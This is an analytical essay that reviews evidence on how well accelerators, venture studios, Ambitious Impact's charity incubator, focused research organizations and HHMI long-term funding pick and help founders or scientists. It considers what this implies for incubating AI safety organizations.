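The choice of accelerator matters, but it doesn't explain most of the differences between startups. Chan, Patel and Phan studied 1,442 startups from 117 accelerators in 22 countries and found that the accelerator accounted for 11–14% of the variation in funding performance and about 17% in revenue change. Some of that may be a selection effect, since better accelerators attract better startups.

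In *Beyond Demo Day*, Baek and Hegde (2026) tried to remove this selection effect for 329 American accelerators, using data on about 750,000 startups. They adapted a method that economists use to judge teachers, which compares how well a teacher's pupils do on average with how well they were predicted to do. Most accelerators had a negative effect compared with joining none, while a few produced large gains. The best accelerators also led weak startups to close sooner, which agrees with Yu's account of why closures can be useful.

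According to NYU Stern's *Most Startup Accelerators Destroy Value*, 60–80% of the programmes were worse for startups than no accelerator. Its list of the best includes Y Combinator, Techstars and Endless Frontier Labs. Hegde founded Endless Frontier Labs, which is a reason to be cautious about the ranking but doesn't explain why so many other programmes did badly. Stronger startups were more likely to join accelerators, so any selection effect the method missed would probably make accelerators look better than they are.

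This finding can be consistent with the positive average that Assenova and Amit report, because a few very good programmes can raise the average. Suppose that seven out of ten incubators each reduce the number of effective organizations by 0.1 per cohort, and the other three each add one. The average gain is 0.23 per cohort, but a funder who picks an incubator at random has a 70% chance of choosing a harmful one. Funding all ten would produce a net gain, but a funder considering a single new incubator needs evidence about that incubator.

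Such evidence is hard to get before the programme has run. Hallen and colleagues found that differences between accelerators did not closely match differences between their local startup scenes, and warn that good accelerator design may depend on many things working together. They advise founders to be cautious about new and unproven programmes, and funders not to expand quickly where mentors and directors lack experience, a particular risk in a young field.

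A track record reveals only slowly whether an incubator is strong. For example, suppose 30% of incubators are strong, with one team in five becoming effective, and the rest are weak, with one team in ten. If a new incubator's first ten teams include two effective organizations, the chance that it is strong rises from 30% to about 40%. After five such cohorts in a row, the chance is about 80%. By then the funder would have paid for 50 teams and would still not know how much of their success came from the programme and how much from choosing good applicants. These figures also depend on the incubator staying equally good from one cohort to the next, which accelerator E apparently did not.

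## How well judges pick winners before the work is done

If most programmes help their teams little, as Baek and Hegde found for accelerators, their results differ mainly because of whom they admit. An incubator that helps little can be reliable only if its judges can tell, from an application and a few interviews, which founders will do well years later.

An incubator has few places, and it wastes any that it gives to founders who could not build an effective organization even with help. Good selection still achieves nothing if the programme makes no difference to the founders it admits.

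### Judging ventures

Investors usually fund the ventures they like, and the funding helps those ventures succeed, which makes it harder to measure how well investors pick winners. MIT's Venture Mentoring Service, which gives free advice to entrepreneurs connected with the university, avoids most of this problem. Its staff wrote a short summary of each new idea and sent it to all active mentors, on average more than 100 experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Each mentor decided independently whether to volunteer. Founders never learned how many mentors had volunteered, and staff normally assigned two to four regardless of that number.

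*Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) compares how many mentors volunteered for each of 652 ventures with whether the venture later had recurring sales. About 22% of the ventures did. Ventures with four more volunteers, roughly one standard deviation, were about 3.8 percentage points more likely to have recurring sales, after adjusting for factors such as industry and whether the venture already had a patent application. The mentors could therefore tell better ideas from worse ones, but only slightly.

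Mentor interest clearly predicted sales among the 221 ventures in research-intensive fields (hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices), but not among web, software and consumer-product ventures. The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, concludes from 537 ventures that experts can effectively judge only those in research-intensive fields. In the 2015 figures, however, the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. For each extra 1% of mentors who volunteered, the chance of sales rose by 2.1 percentage points in research-intensive fields (standard error 1.0) and 0.9 points elsewhere (standard error 0.9), a gap of 1.2 points with a standard error of about 1.3.

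A real difference is plausible because a venture built around an invention usually ends up selling that invention, while a web startup can switch to another product within weeks, making the judges' opinion of the first one irrelevant. AI safety organizations could resemble either kind. An alignment group may start from a definite research idea, but it can often switch to another easily.

Judges did worse in a Nigerian business plan competition that drew 23,844 applications. After a first screening and a short training course for applicants, 20 judges marked more than 4,500 anonymous plans, typically spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared the scores of about 2,500 applicants with their results three years later. They analysed winners and losers separately because winners received grants averaging almost $50,000, which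 helped their firms grow.

Among the losers, applicants with higher scores were no more likely to be running a business, and their firms had no more employees, sales or profits. Among the winners, higher scores went with more employees, but this link was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for high scorers' larger grants. Careless marking is unlikely to explain these results, since an independent team re-marked 204 plans and found the marking sound. There were also differences to predict, since among winners still in business, a firm near the top had five times as many employees as one near the bottom.

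Machine-learning models did little better. McKenzie and Sansone tested three machine-learning methods using up to 566 facts about each applicant. The best models typically identified only 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, while picking a tenth of the firms at random would identify about 10% of them. In a summary for the World Bank, they add that a short test of abstract reasoning alone often did as well as the models.

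The MIT mentors may have done better partly because more of them judged each venture. In Nigeria, 20 judges shared more than 4,500 long plans, so each plan probably had very few readers. Each MIT summary went to more than 100 mentors on average, and averaging many opinions cancels out individual errors. This may also explain why interest from mentors outside a venture's industry predicted success at MIT while interest from industry specialists did not, since the outsiders outnumbered the specialists by about 110 to 30. When Scott and colleagues defined specialists more broadly, the groups were nearly equal in size and their predictions no longer clearly differed. An incubator with three people reading applications could therefore gain by sending one-page summaries to thirty outsiders.

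Judges may also predict the wrong kind of success. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied a Chicago investor that considered more than 8,000 young companies, scored 366 in detail and invested in 114. About 32% of its investments raised over $10 million, compared with 15% of the companies it scored but rejected. The investor gave little operational help, so good selection probably explains much of the difference, though its funding may have helped.

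The investor's scores for the founding team predicted which companies would raise their first $1 million, but not which would raise $10 million or survive. Its scores for the market and product predicted those later results better. Judges who favour impressive founders may be predicting whom other funders will like. An AI safety incubator that checked its judgment against early donations could look accurate even if its staff couldn't recognize good research.

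### Ranking research proposals

Grant reviewers do a job closer to an AI safety incubator's, because they judge research that nobody has done yet. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), expert panels rank proposals by percentile. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The link with citations held even among applicants with similar publication records, so the panels were doing more than rewarding past success.

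*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that panels had placed in the best 20%, since the NIH seldom funds anything below that today. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

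The two findings are compatible. With so many grants, researchers can detect a difference in averages that is too small to help choose between two particular proposals. Reviewers may be able to recognize the top 2% and the clearly weak proposals but not rank those in between. Even their success with the top 2% could partly reflect fame, if well-known scientists get both better scores and more citations for the same quality of work.

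Reviewers also often disagree about the same proposal. *Registered report protocol*, a plan to study that disagreement, quotes a recent literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor" of research performance.

Review may still be useful, because panels may be best at rejecting bad proposals. The NIH data can't test this, since they include only funded grants. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% of proposals and then choose among them by lottery. An incubator could choose among its finalists the same way. If its ranking of them is close to guesswork, this would barely lower the quality of its picks. Over many cohorts, the lottery would also produce the randomized comparison that AI safety incubators lack.

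### From a judge's accuracy to a cohort

Suppose 200 people apply to an incubator and ten of them (5%) could found an effective organization. If the selectors admit 60% of those ten and 10% of the other 190, they admit six people who could found an effective organization and 19 who could not. The six make up 24% of those admitted.

In general, let b be the share of applicants who are strong, h the share of strong applicants whom selectors admit, and f the share of the rest whom they admit by mistake. The strong share of those admitted is

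bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

The table keeps h at 60% and varies the other two numbers.

| Strong share of applicants | Strong share of those admitted, if f = 10% | Strong share of those admitted, if f = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 3% |
| 2% | 11% | 6% |
| 5% | 24% | 14% |
| 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 60% | 43% |

Equally skilled selectors can admit a mostly strong cohort or an almost entirely weak one, depending on who applies. If the incubator advertises more widely and gets 400 applicants, but still only ten strong ones, the same selectors would admit six strong founders and 39 others, and the strong share of the cohort would fall from 24% to 13%. Attracting better applicants can help as much as judging them better. Doubling the strong share of applicants from 5% to 10% would raise the strong share of the cohort to 40%, while halving the mistaken admissions would raise it to 39%.

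Selection also makes a cohort with no strong founders less likely. If 24% of admitted founders are strong, a cohort of ten has about a 6% chance of containing none, compared with 60% if the incubator picked applicants at random. Strong founders can still fail. Suppose the programme raises a strong founder's chance of building an effective organization by 20 percentage points and does nothing for the others. It would then add an average of about 0.5 effective organizations per cohort of ten, compared with 0.1 under random admission.

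The 60% and 10% in this example are probably optimistic. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1.9% of young American startups become very large successes, meaning they raise over $500 million or are sold or listed for more than that. The rate was 3.2% for Y Combinator's startups and 5.6% for those of top investment firms. If the selectors in the example chose from a pool with the 1.9% rate, about 10% of their picks would be very large successes. The top firms' record is closer to the table's right-hand column, where selectors wrongly admit 20%. Even that may overstate their judgment, because investors also help their companies and the best founders seek out famous firms.

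Chen and colleagues also asked nine AI models to pick the successful founders from 9,000 anonymous profiles, 9% of which belonged to successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 59% of the successes, but only 17% of its picks were right, so it must have wrongly picked about 28% of the other founders. DeepSeek-V3 was right in 59% of its picks but found only 3% of the successes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. An incubator would still have to choose between missing good founders and admitting weak ones.

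### Choosing people for AI safety work

The closest evidence from AI safety concerns researchers, not founders. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, the research training programme, and about 120 received offers. To improve its next round, MATS (2026) compared past fellows' applications with mentors' ratings of the fellows' work.

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in these ratings in three earlier cohorts. Part of that would be chance, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows and there were several predictors. MATS concluded that selectors could at best identify people unlikely to succeed, and that ranking within the top fifth was largely guesswork. NIH grants show a similar pattern.

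MATS also found in *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* that scores on a coding test predicted who was admitted but not how mentors rated them. It recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. But only admitted fellows have ratings, and those admitted despite a poor coding score probably had some other strength, which would hide the test's value within that group. The test might still be good at screening out weak applicants. The MIT results have a similar limit, since mentor interest no longer predicted sales among ventures that had already won professional funding.

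Applications were somewhat more useful for predicting who would publish after the programme. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a statistical model ranked a fellow who later published above one who did not about 72–78% of the time. But MATS tested the model on the same fellows it had used to build it, so the model would probably do worse with new applicants. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues looked at a longer period and found that admission measures for students training as both doctors and scientists did not predict which of them would later work in research-oriented places.

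People who select research founders can reasonably expect to reject most clearly unsuitable applicants and sometimes recognize an outstanding one. If strong applicants are rare, most of the founders they admit will probably not be strong. Clear signs of a startup's success can take seven to ten years to appear, according to *YC Bench* (2026), a test of forecasts about Y Combinator startups. An AI safety incubator would have run many cohorts by then, so the people choosing its founders would have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

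Nobody appears to have published data linking AI safety incubators' scores for applicants to what those applicants later achieved. MATS has some of the data such a study would need. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors judged that 16% of the scholars they evaluated could found an AI safety organization within a year. An easy first test of the mentors' judgment would be to check which scholars did so and whether anyone used those organizations' results.

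A proper test would follow rejected applicants too, because selectors who track only the people they admitted can't know how many strong founders they missed. The people judging the later work would also need to be unaware of the original scores. If an incubator ranked its applicants, as Start-Up Chile did, researchers could use the same records to estimate the programme's effect on applicants near the cut-off.

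The organizers in Nigeria asked judges which firms were most likely to succeed, not which would gain most from a grant. An incubator that chose founders the same way could fill its programme with people who didn't need it, even if its judges predicted success perfectly.

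## Venture studios and charity incubators that start from the idea

Judges at most incubators assess founders and their ideas together, often in under an hour, and they aren't very good at assessing either. Venture studios and some charity incubators assess the two separately. Their staff collect many ideas, spend months researching them and drop most, then recruit founders for the few that remain.

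In the formula N(pq − p₀q₀), this should raise q, the share of surviving organizations that are effective, because fewer teams start with a hopeless idea. It could also lower p₀q₀, because someone recruited for an idea they had never considered would probably not have started that organization alone, though they might have started a different one.

### How Flagship Pioneering tests ideas

Flagship Pioneering, the Massachusetts company that launched the vaccine maker Moderna, creates biotechnology companies in four stages, according to Flagship Pioneering's *Process*. Its scientists first pose a speculative "what if" question and ask outside experts to look for weaknesses in it. They carry out 80 to 100 of these explorations a year. Eight to ten become prototype companies, which test the science in the laboratory, and Flagship closes those whose science fails. Six to eight a year then get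 a name, substantial money from Flagship, a board and a chief executive, before outside investors come in at the last stage.

Flagship gives each prototype company a number instead of a name. *Noubar Afeyan on the Flagship model for 'entrepreneuring'* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025) quotes Afeyan, who runs Flagship, as saying that this makes the company easier to shut down. Moderna's chief executive joined Flagship as a partner before he took over Moderna, which was then Flagship's eighteenth life sciences company.

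Flagship's success rate depends heavily on whether one counts from ideas, prototypes or companies. Its website implies that roughly three-quarters of prototype companies become real ones. Afeyan's figures imply fewer than half, with six or seven of about 15 prototypes surviving each year. Both rates leave out the explorations that never became prototypes. Flagship has about 90 explorations and seven new companies a year, so any success rate per company is about 13 times the rate per idea.

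It is also hard to say which companies have failed. In 2023, PharmaVoice reported that Flagship had helped launch over 140 companies and that roughly 20 companies it funded had closed. One of these, Kaleido Biosciences, raised $75 million on the stock market and shut down three years later, so it would count as a success by stock market listings but a failure by survival. In October 2026, Flagship merged three of its companies into a new company, Etcelera (Wu, 2026, *Flagship blends three biotech startups to form Etcelera*). The merger could count as three survivors, one survivor, or three closures and one launch.

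Flagship has produced companies for 25 years, which makes it a good example of a repeatable process, though not necessarily one with predictable results. Afeyan says nobody can estimate the chance of success for the kind of idea Flagship pursues. The company is now trying its method outside Massachusetts for the first time, with an initial £100 million for a London laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *Flagship Pioneering Commits Initial £100 Million to London Company-Creation Lab* (2026).

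### The numbers behind the studios' reputation

There are now more than 1,100 venture studios, about seven times as many as in 2013, according to Enhance (2026), a company that helps build them. Many studios advertise with the same few statistics, which come from the Global Startup Studio Network. The table gives the versions published by Signature Block's *Venture studios & incubations* and by Bundl, which promotes studios to corporations. A seed round is a startup's first substantial outside investment, and a Series A is usually the next one.

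| Measure | Studio startups | Traditional startups |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a seed round | 84% | Not given |
| Reach Series A | 72% | 42% |
| Time from founding to Series A | 25 months | 56 months |
| Average yearly return | 53% | 21.3% |

Signature Block also cites a "30% higher success rate", which could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 10% to 40%.

The people who collected these numbers wanted studios to look good. Global Startup Studio Network's 2020 white paper, *Disrupting the Venture Landscape*, says it was published to teach people about the model's "advantages". The network's partner, Enhance, says countless studios have used the data to raise money and recruit. GoingVC's *The Rise of Venture Studios* traces the widely cited figures mostly to the studio industry's own research.

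The numbers also change as people repeat them. In High Alpha's *Why Venture Studios Are the Future of Company Building*, the 72% that reach Series A are a share of only the startups that had already raised a seed round. If 84% raise a seed round, about 60% of all studio startups reach Series A. M Accelerator's *Venture Studios vs Traditional VC* gives studios a "success rate" of 84%, apparently the share that raised a seed round, and compares it with the survival rate of ordinary startups.

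Much of the studios' apparent advantage could come from survivorship bias, the error of judging a group only by the members that lasted long enough to be counted. Suppose 20 studios launch ten startups each. At ten of the studios, half of the startups reach Series A. At the other ten, only one in ten do, and those studios close. A survey of the remaining studios would give a success rate of 50%, although the rate across all 20 is 30%. The survey would also miss the weak ideas that studios drop before launch.

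The figures for time to Series A have a similar problem. A startup founded three years ago may have reached Series A in 25 months, but it can't have taken 56. If the average includes only startups that have already reached Series A, it leaves out the slow ones, especially when the startups are young. Since most studios opened recently, this would make their startups look faster than they are.

A fair test would compare studio startups with others that had equally good ideas, founders and funding. No academic study appears to do this well. Moiana and colleagues' interviews with Italian studios explain how studios work, and *Venture Studios Demystified* draws on conversations with more than 20 studio leaders, but neither can show what would have happened without a studio. Comparing only startups that were acquired or went public would not help, because it leaves out every failure.

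Founders also give up equity in exchange for a studio's help. Enhance puts the studio's usual share at 30–60%. If a studio takes 40%, founders keep 60% and break even only if the company is worth 67% more, on average, than one they would have owned outright. Raising the success rate from 10% to 13% would not be enough. If successful companies were worth the same either way, the founders' expected return would be 78% (1.3 × 0.6) of what it would have been without the studio. The deal may still suit someone who has no idea of their own or can't afford to develop one. Nonprofits have no shares to give away, so their incubators need donors to cover costs.

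### How Ambitious Impact starts a charity

Ambitious Impact (AIM), a London nonprofit, applies the method to charities. It was called Charity Entrepreneurship until 2024 and still uses that name for its main incubation programme.

AIM's staff begin with long lists of ideas. In one research round that ended in 2024, they cut about 130 ideas for helping farmed animals to three, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's annual report (2025). In another, they cut about 240 ideas in global health and development to four. AIM then chooses 10 to 20 people for each programme from thousands of applicants.

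Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026) describes the next eight weeks. Participants try different ideas and partners while they learn to budget, plan and judge evidence on cost-effectiveness. AIM now encourages them to disagree early, because conflict between co-founders is a common reason charities fail. About a quarter of the new organizations depart from AIM's initial guidance, for instance by changing the theory of how the charity will help people.

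At the end of the program, participants ask a group of about thirty individual donors for money, and roughly 85% get enough for their first year. These donors already like AIM's work, so their funding is weak evidence that the new charities are good.

Based on AIM's accounts, launching a charity costs roughly £180,000 to £320,000, including a typical first grant of £100,000 but not the value of the founders' time. AIM spent £3.95 million in the year to March 2025, including £1.97 million in grants. The remaining £1.98 million paid for all its programmes, which launched nine charities, five groups that raise money for effective charities, and 11 companies. Dividing this sum by the nine charities gives £220,000 each before the first grant, which is too high because the money also paid for the other launches. Dividing it by all 25 organizations gives £79,000, which is probably too low for a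 charity because the charities required more research.

### How many of its charities succeed

AIM has launched more than 50 charities. In 2023, when it had launched 23, it estimated in *After launch how are CE charities progressing* that 40% of them matched or exceeded the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their fields. Another 40% were having some effect but were less cost-effective, or it was too early to tell. The remaining 20% had closed or might close.

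Later estimates are slightly less favourable. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* (September 2025), Savoie estimated that about a third of the charities become leaders in their field. His successor, Samantha Kagel, told Coefficient Giving that about 25% close within two years. These changes are too small to show that AIM is getting worse. Forty percent of 23 charities is about nine, and a true success rate from roughly 22% to 59% could easily produce that result.

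Kagel thinks AIM might do better if more of its charities closed, because an organization with mediocre results ties up money and staff. One charity that closed, the Maternal Health Initiative, had started from extensive research on services for women after childbirth. When its founders collected their own data, they learned that earlier studies had measured the wrong outcomes. This looks like a useful fast failure, since the founders closed the charity because of evidence about its work.

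One reader of the 2023 figures called them "implausibly good", and another asked whether AIM's way of measuring its success was circular. If staff choose an idea because research suggests it is cost-effective, and later use the same research to estimate the charity's effect, the charity will look successful even if the research was wrong. Savoie agreed that this is a real concern and proposed relying on outside evaluators.

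Nine of AIM's charities, almost 20% of the total, have received money from GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches which global health charities do the most good per dollar. GiveWell would not consider the AIM charities that help animals. It gave nearly $2 million to expand one of the nine, Ansh, which trains nurses in India to help parents keep premature babies warm through skin-to-skin contact. These grants are the best outside evidence for AIM's record, because GiveWell does its own research and has no stake in AIM's reputation. But they are partly based on what GiveWell expects a charity to do next.

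The incubator itself has had less scrutiny. Giving What We Can writes in *AIM* that it knows of no impact-focused evaluator that has directly assessed the incubator. *Optimizing Cost-Effectiveness for Impact-Driven Charities*, from the research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), explains a method IPA developed to estimate how cost-effective AIM's charities are. The method gives AIM a better way to judge its charities, but it doesn't evaluate the incubator.

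AIM also advertises how many people its charities have reached, a figure that had risen to 75 million by 2026. A reader of the 2023 post objected that anyone could reach a million people in Uganda with $10,000 of radio messages, whether or not the messages did any good.

Savoie compares AIM's success rate of a third with about a tenth for similar charities that started elsewhere. If the programme caused the whole difference, nine launches a year would yield about two extra field-leading charities. But AIM picks its founders from thousands of applicants, and Savoie admits that part of the advantage is reputation, because some funders prefer an AIM charity to an identical one from elsewhere. If an AIM charity wins a grant that would otherwise have gone to an equally good charity, the grant does no additional good.

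AIM's only published figures on what founders would have done otherwise come from Founding to Give, a programme for founders who pledged to donate half of what they earned from selling their companies. *AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas, T.K. and Ambitious Impact, 2026) reports that AIM ended it after two cohorts and 24 startups to concentrate on nonprofits. In surveys before the programme, the median founder estimated a 65–75% chance of founding something within three years anyway. The founders also said they would have donated about 10% of their earnings without the pledge. The programme may therefore have changed how much they will donate far more than whether they started a company. Any incubator could easily ask applicants what they would do otherwise.

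Savoie says that who the co-founders are predicts a charity's results better than anything else AIM tracks. Ideas could still be important, because AIM has already rejected about 98% of them. The rest may be similar in quality, which would make differences between founders matter more. If AIM launched charities from ideas drawn at random, the idea might well be the better predictor.

AIM can reliably launch four or five charities per cohort, as it did in three successive cohorts in 2024 and 2025. It is much less certain that each cohort will include an exceptional one. One of AIM's biggest successes is the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which works with governments in over 40 countries to reduce lead poisoning. AIM wants at least one exceptional charity per cohort but acknowledges that it does not fully understand what causes such success.

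### Which conditions carry over to AI safety

AIM has not extended its charity programme to AI safety, although other groups tried to incubate AI risk projects from 2020 onwards. Its 2026 rounds covered animals, global health, climate and philanthropy, and it has reserved the round that starts in February 2027 for animals. Some of the for-profit startups used AI, for example to detect insurance fraud, but they were not AI safety organizations.

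Starting from the idea suits global health partly because researchers have already tested many ways to help. *Announcing four new charities!* (Ambitious Impact, 2025) cites more than 20 randomized trials of the skin-to-skin care that Ansh provides. After Ansh showed it could deliver this care in India, Ambitious Impact launched another organization to do the same in Nigeria. The founders could concentrate on delivering a treatment already known to work.

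Researchers can also compare very different projects in the same unit, such as the disability-adjusted life year, a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. AIM estimated that preventing the loss of one such year could cost $20 through research into sources of lead poisoning, or $12 through better regulation of battery recycling. Charity Entrepreneurship warns that such estimates are "very rough best guesses", so a difference between $12 and $20 may mean little, though one between $12 and $12,000 would be enough to reject the more expensive idea.

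Finally, the founders don't need to be scientists. Savoie prefers an entrepreneur with no research skills to a researcher with no entrepreneurial skills, because AIM's staff have already done most of the research. He says academics "have categorically struggled" in the programme.

Alignment research mostly lacks these conditions. An incubator's staff could list many open questions, but they couldn't look up which answers will make future AI systems safer, because finding that out is the new organization's job. They also have no agreed unit for comparing a method that detects deception with one that prevents it. A generalist can run the office, but someone also has to notice when an experiment is misleading and change direction, so an alignment group may most need the kind of academics who struggle at AIM.

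Flagship is a closer model, because it does original experiments before committing to a company. An alignment incubator could similarly test many ideas on small AI models and recruit founders for those that worked. This would be cheaper than laboratory biology, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a more capable one. Clinical trials eventually show whether a biotech company's drug works, but an alignment group may have no equivalent test before people start relying on its method. Some useful products, such as datasets and testing software, are easier to specify in advance, and focused research organizations exist to build such things.

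Evaluation work meets more of the conditions. METR and others have already tested frontier models, so a new organization could adapt an existing method to another danger or serve companies that have no evaluator. The six AI companies that agreed to hire auditors have created some demand. An incubator can therefore describe a plausible organization before finding founders. It can calculate the cost of testing a model, but not how much harm the test prevents, because that depends on what the company would have released without it.

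AIM has faced a similar problem with a proposed charity evaluator. Charity Entrepreneurship assumed a 56% chance of success and expected the new evaluator to influence much less money than existing ones had in their first five years. It could make that calculation because older evaluators had records of the donations they had moved, whereas AI evaluators have no comparable record of harm prevented.

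AIM also wanted the founders of this evaluator to have strong research skills, though it usually prefers generalists. An AI evaluation organization would need those skills even more, because its staff have to recognize when a test has missed a dangerous ability. An incubator could write the plan and recruit someone to run the organization, but it should find the person who will design the tests before it decides which tests to offer.

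## Research organizations created on purpose

A focused research organization is a nonprofit with a full-time team, one technical goal and a planned end. It builds a tool or dataset that many scientists would use but that others have little reason to make. University laboratories rarely employ enough engineers for such work, and companies can't easily profit from something they give away. Focused research organizations resemble AI safety groups more than startups or charities do, because both produce research.

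### What focused research organizations have delivered

Convergent Research, an American nonprofit, has been launching focused research organizations since 2021. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025), which Convergent's founders wrote with two co-authors, says these organizations usually have 10 to 30 full-time employees and a budget of $20–50 million over three to seven years. Each organization plans from the start what will happen to its tool afterwards. A permanent foundation, a government body or a company might take it over.

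Convergent asks scientists which missing tools hold back their fields, then drops any project that a university, company or government laboratory could do. If nobody else would build the tool, the counterfactual term p₀q₀ is close to zero. But Convergent makes this judgment itself, and nobody appears to have checked how often other groups built the tools it passed over.

The table shows six of the nine organizations in the founders' list.

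| Organization | Goal | Result by autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean FRO | Better software for computer-checked mathematics | AI systems from two companies used Lean to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Parallel Squared | Make protein analysis of single cells 100 times cheaper and more accurate | Analyses over 27 times as many samples at once |
| EvE Bio | Map how existing drugs act on the body | Released the largest public dataset of its kind |
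| E11 Bio | Cut the cost of mapping brain wiring a hundredfold | Developed new mapping methods |
| Forest Neurotech | Read and alter brain activity with ultrasound | Made the first human brain images with an ultrasound chip |
| Dragonfly | Build a telescope to map faint matter | Tested a prototype on the sky |

Lean, which lets mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check, has the best record of use by others. Its entry is the only one of the nine that lists outside users. However, Lean existed before Convergent took an interest in it, so the new organization doesn't deserve all the credit. The other eight may just need more time, since even a good dataset has few users when it is first released.

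The list gives an achievement for every organization and mentions no missed targets. Marblestone and colleagues describe difficult changes of strategy and leadership but don't name the organizations involved. Convergent counts ten American launches, one more than the list contains. No independent assessment of these organizations appears to exist, so a funder can't calculate a success rate.

The cost is much easier to estimate. Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million for almost a dozen organizations, or roughly $35 million each. Ambitious Impact could launch about a hundred charities with $35 million.

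Convergent also had to change how it managed the work. At first, many of its proposals copied the US defence research agency DARPA, which writes numerical targets into contracts years ahead. Scientists couldn't forecast the right targets that far in advance, so teams now keep a fixed long-term aim and revise their near-term goals several times a year. They also set tests that a project must pass to continue. Startup measures such as revenue and number of users didn't suit research tools either.

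Some of the scientists who led these organizations struggled to make quick decisions and manage a growing staff. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience. A three-month incubation programme could teach some of these skills, but Convergent's staff also sit on the organizations' boards and deal with their funders for years.

### A residency in Britain and plans in the United States

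In 2025, Convergent Research ran a six-month residency, closer to an incubator, with the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. The goal was to launch at least one organization, according to Convergent's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025).

Nearly 100 teams applied for the residency. According to Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations*, the selection included a five-page proposal, an hour-long interview and a day of pitches and workshops. Five teams entered the residency, and Convergent Research (2026) announced two launches the following April. Meridial received an initial £14 million to build a microscope that tracks connections in living brains, and Echo Labs received £7 million to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems. Another team had planned hardware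 to help govern AI, but that project was not one of the two launched.

Two launches from five teams beat the target, but five teams is a very small sample. The result is consistent with a true launch rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. A launch also shows only that ARIA agreed to fund the organization. Neither organization has had time to produce a tool that others use.

A separate British scheme gave 12 shortlisted teams up to £100,000 each to develop their proposals. *Research Ventures Catalyst successful applications* (2024), from the UK science ministry DSIT, records that three of them then won further funding. One of the three, Bind Research, is another focused research organization and studies proteins that are hard to target with drugs.

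In December 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, an initiative to start and expand independent research organizations. Each would get $10–50 million a year for at least four years, according to *NSF Tech Labs Will Award Up to $50 Million Per Year* (Klein, 2026). Over four years, that is $40–200 million per organization, and most of that range is more than a focused research organization costs. The American Institute of Physics reported that NSF expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026. It also described an earlier proposal from Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for 25 "X-Labs" with similar yearly budgets for seven years. These would cost $1.75–8.75 billion in total.

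Tech Labs would suit some kinds of AI safety work better than others. A notice from NJIT, a university in New Jersey, says the teams should produce commercially viable platforms ready for private investment. A company that makes testing software might qualify, but a group that studies why models deceive people would have trouble describing its results as a product.

### Long funding for proven scientists

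Unlike Convergent, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of American biomedical research, chooses scientists and lets them decide what to work on. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 of the institute's investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were small, so the prizewinners relied mainly on federal grants from the NIH.

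Most Howard Hughes appointments in the study initially lasted five years, and the institute usually renewed them at least once. Scientists who failed a review got two more years of funding while they looked for other support. A typical NIH grant lasted three years, paid for a specified project, and ended if the agency didn't renew it.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute was lenient early on. About 16% of its investigators lost their appointments at the first review, and 28% of the rest did at the second. Publishing more in the previous term improved an investigator's chances of renewal only at the second review.

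The researchers couldn't compare investigators with the institute's runners-up because they had no data on them. They instead gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier publications, funding and other traits made them look like Howard Hughes investigators, and then compared how much each group's output changed. They estimated that an appointment led to:

- 39% more papers
- 55% more papers among the most-cited 5% in the life sciences
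- 97% more among the most-cited 1%

Howard Hughes investigators also published about 35% more flops, meaning papers that ranked below anything they had published before. This is evidence that the appointments encouraged riskier work. If the institute had only picked better scientists, its investigators should have had more successes but not more failures. The investigators' research topics also changed more after appointment, and NIH reviewers gave their grant applications worse scores.

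The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Based on the published standard error, the 97% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 215%. A simpler before-and-after comparison gives 44%. The blog Nintil suggests the effect may be implausibly large. Before their appointments, Howard Hughes investigators already had more than twice as many papers in the top 1% as the prize winners, and the judges may have recognized scientists who were about to do even better.

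Howard Hughes investigators' generous budgets may also explain part of the difference, since the investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The study therefore can't show that a funder with a fixed budget would get more good research by giving fewer people longer support.

The two groups published at similar rates for about three years after appointment, and their rates diverged only after four or five years. If an AI safety group benefited from long funding in the same way, its donors would see nothing unusual when its first one-year grant ran out, and they might well conclude that the extra freedom had achieved nothing.

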